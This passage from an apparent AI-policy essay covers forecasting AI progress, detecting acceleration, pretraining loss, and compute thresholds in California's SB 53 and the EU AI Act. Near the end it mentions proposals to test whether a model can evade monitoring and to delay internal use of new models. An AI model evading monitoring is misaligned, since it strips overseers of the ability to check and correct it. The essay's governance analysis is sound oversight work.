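Some observations would justify changing the total by more than a point or two. If leading models stopped improving for two years while companies kept spending, it would make sense to move weight from current learning to a new kind. Moving 0.20 would lower the total by six points. If AI agents began to invent training methods as good as the best human ones, the chance for a new kind of learning might rise from 0.50 to 0.70, which would add seven points.

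It is harder to notice such changes quickly. Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that progress really has doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a doubling. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

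0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

An alarm is a reason to look more closely, and Ho and colleagues recommend using it that way.

Pretraining loss is another candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that AI companies use such figures to set common limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Anyone watching only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models, and a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than the more capable o3.

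Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. The first measure would give early notice of automated invention. But all three depend on access to a few large companies, so they wouldn't reveal a small team with an unusual idea.

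The main sign of a breakthrough without learning would be performance on open-ended tasks that improves steadily with more computing power, as in the university group's imagined results. Another record on geometry problems or SAT formulas shouldn't change the forecast much. A hidden set of software projects can test a trained model, a brain-like learner or two million lines of hand-written logic equally well, so evaluators can prepare for surprises without guessing which kind of system will produce them.

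### Laws that count training operations

Forecasters can revise an estimate quickly, but a law based on the wrong measure may stay in force for years. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

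Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute. A developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they are expensive and need many chips. For several years, the models that used the most compute were usually the most capable.

That link has weakened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more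 efficiently.

A lower threshold buys time, but perhaps not much. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, better algorithms will eventually bring it down to 10²⁵:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The higher rates may be the relevant ones for this purpose, because they measure how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute.

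The same difficulty affects several proposed international agreements, which would have countries monitor large computing centres so that nobody could train a dangerous model in secret. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans, since smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough to train one. A reply points out that McCandlish spoke of most models, so the strongest ones may still have used more computing power.

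A system without learning would escape these rules entirely, because it uses no training compute. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data, so the university group's program would fall outside it however capable it was. The EU's definition of an AI system includes programs that reason from encoded knowledge, but they would never reach the compute threshold for systemic risk. Byrnes's scenario is also a problem for these laws. Based on the weights in the sum above, it deserves more of lawmakers' attention, because its branch has a weight of 0.35.

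Lawmakers could add triggers that don't depend on how a system works. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research. Kaplan suggests combining tests of ability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. A revenue threshold also applies regardless of method, but it would miss a small team with no customers. A test of ability would catch that team's system if somebody ran it, but a developer that isn't legally required to register has little reason to ask for one.
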